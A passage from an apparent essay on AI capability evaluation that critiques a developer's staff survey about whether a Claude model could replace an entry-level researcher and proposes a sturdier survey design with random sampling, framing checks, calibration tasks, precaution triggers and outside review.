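Anthropic argued that its own staff avoid giving Claude the kinds of task that had slowed programmers down in METR's trial. That is plausible, and the interviews support it. However, METR's programmers could also choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. Only a comparison of similar tasks done with and without Claude could show whether Anthropic's staff choose better.

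### A better staff survey

A developer could correct most of these faults without much expense. Suppose it wants to know whether its newest model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It could proceed as follows:

1. It draws 120 people at random from all its technical teams and gives each of them at least two weeks with the final version of the model. An outside organisation collects the answers and keeps the names secret.
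2. It defines the outcome precisely. For example, the model counts as a replacement if independent graders accept at least 16 of its results on 20 week-long projects, when the model has received only the help that a new employee would get.
3. Each respondent gives any percentage from 0 to 100, explains the main reason for it and records how many hours they have used the model. A few test questions show whether they have understood the definition.
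4. A random half of respondents first list what the model can do, and the other half first list what it can't do. The title and introduction are neutral.
5. The outside organisation follows up with a random third of respondents, whatever they answered. It publishes the first answers and the revised ones, and reports missing answers as missing.
6. Before anyone responds, the developer publishes the result that will trigger stricter precautions.

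With 120 respondents instead of 16, the standard error of a share near 30% falls from about 11 percentage points to 4. Giving each half of the respondents a different question order also lets the developer measure the effect of framing. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point difference between the two halves' averages would be just over twice its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should then publish both averages.

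The trigger could be an average probability above 10%, or more than one respondent in ten giving one above 50%. The first answers from five of Anthropic's 16 respondents would have exceeded the second limit, so the stricter precautions would have applied to Opus 4.6 regardless of the follow-up. Since Anthropic wrote the sabotage report anyway, the rule would have required little extra work in that case.

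To measure calibration, the developer would also ask each respondent to estimate the model's chance of completing each of 20 smaller tasks from the coming month's work. The model would then attempt the tasks, and graders would judge the results without knowing the estimates. If staff expected it to complete 70% of the tasks and it completed 45%, they would have overrated it by 25 percentage points on work similar to their own. The error might differ for week-long projects, so the developer should report it next to the survey result instead of using it to correct the answers.

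An outside reviewer should receive the anonymous answers, the follow-up notes and the task results, and the developer should not be able to veto the review. Three months later, the developer would give the model the 20 projects from the definition, with the best scaffolding built by then, and give comparable projects to new employees. Graders would score both sets of results without knowing who had produced them. If the model succeeded on 9 projects and the new employees on 17, the staff who had given a low probability of replacement would have been right about this model. The developer could then give their answers more weight in the next survey if their estimates for the smaller tasks had also been accurate.
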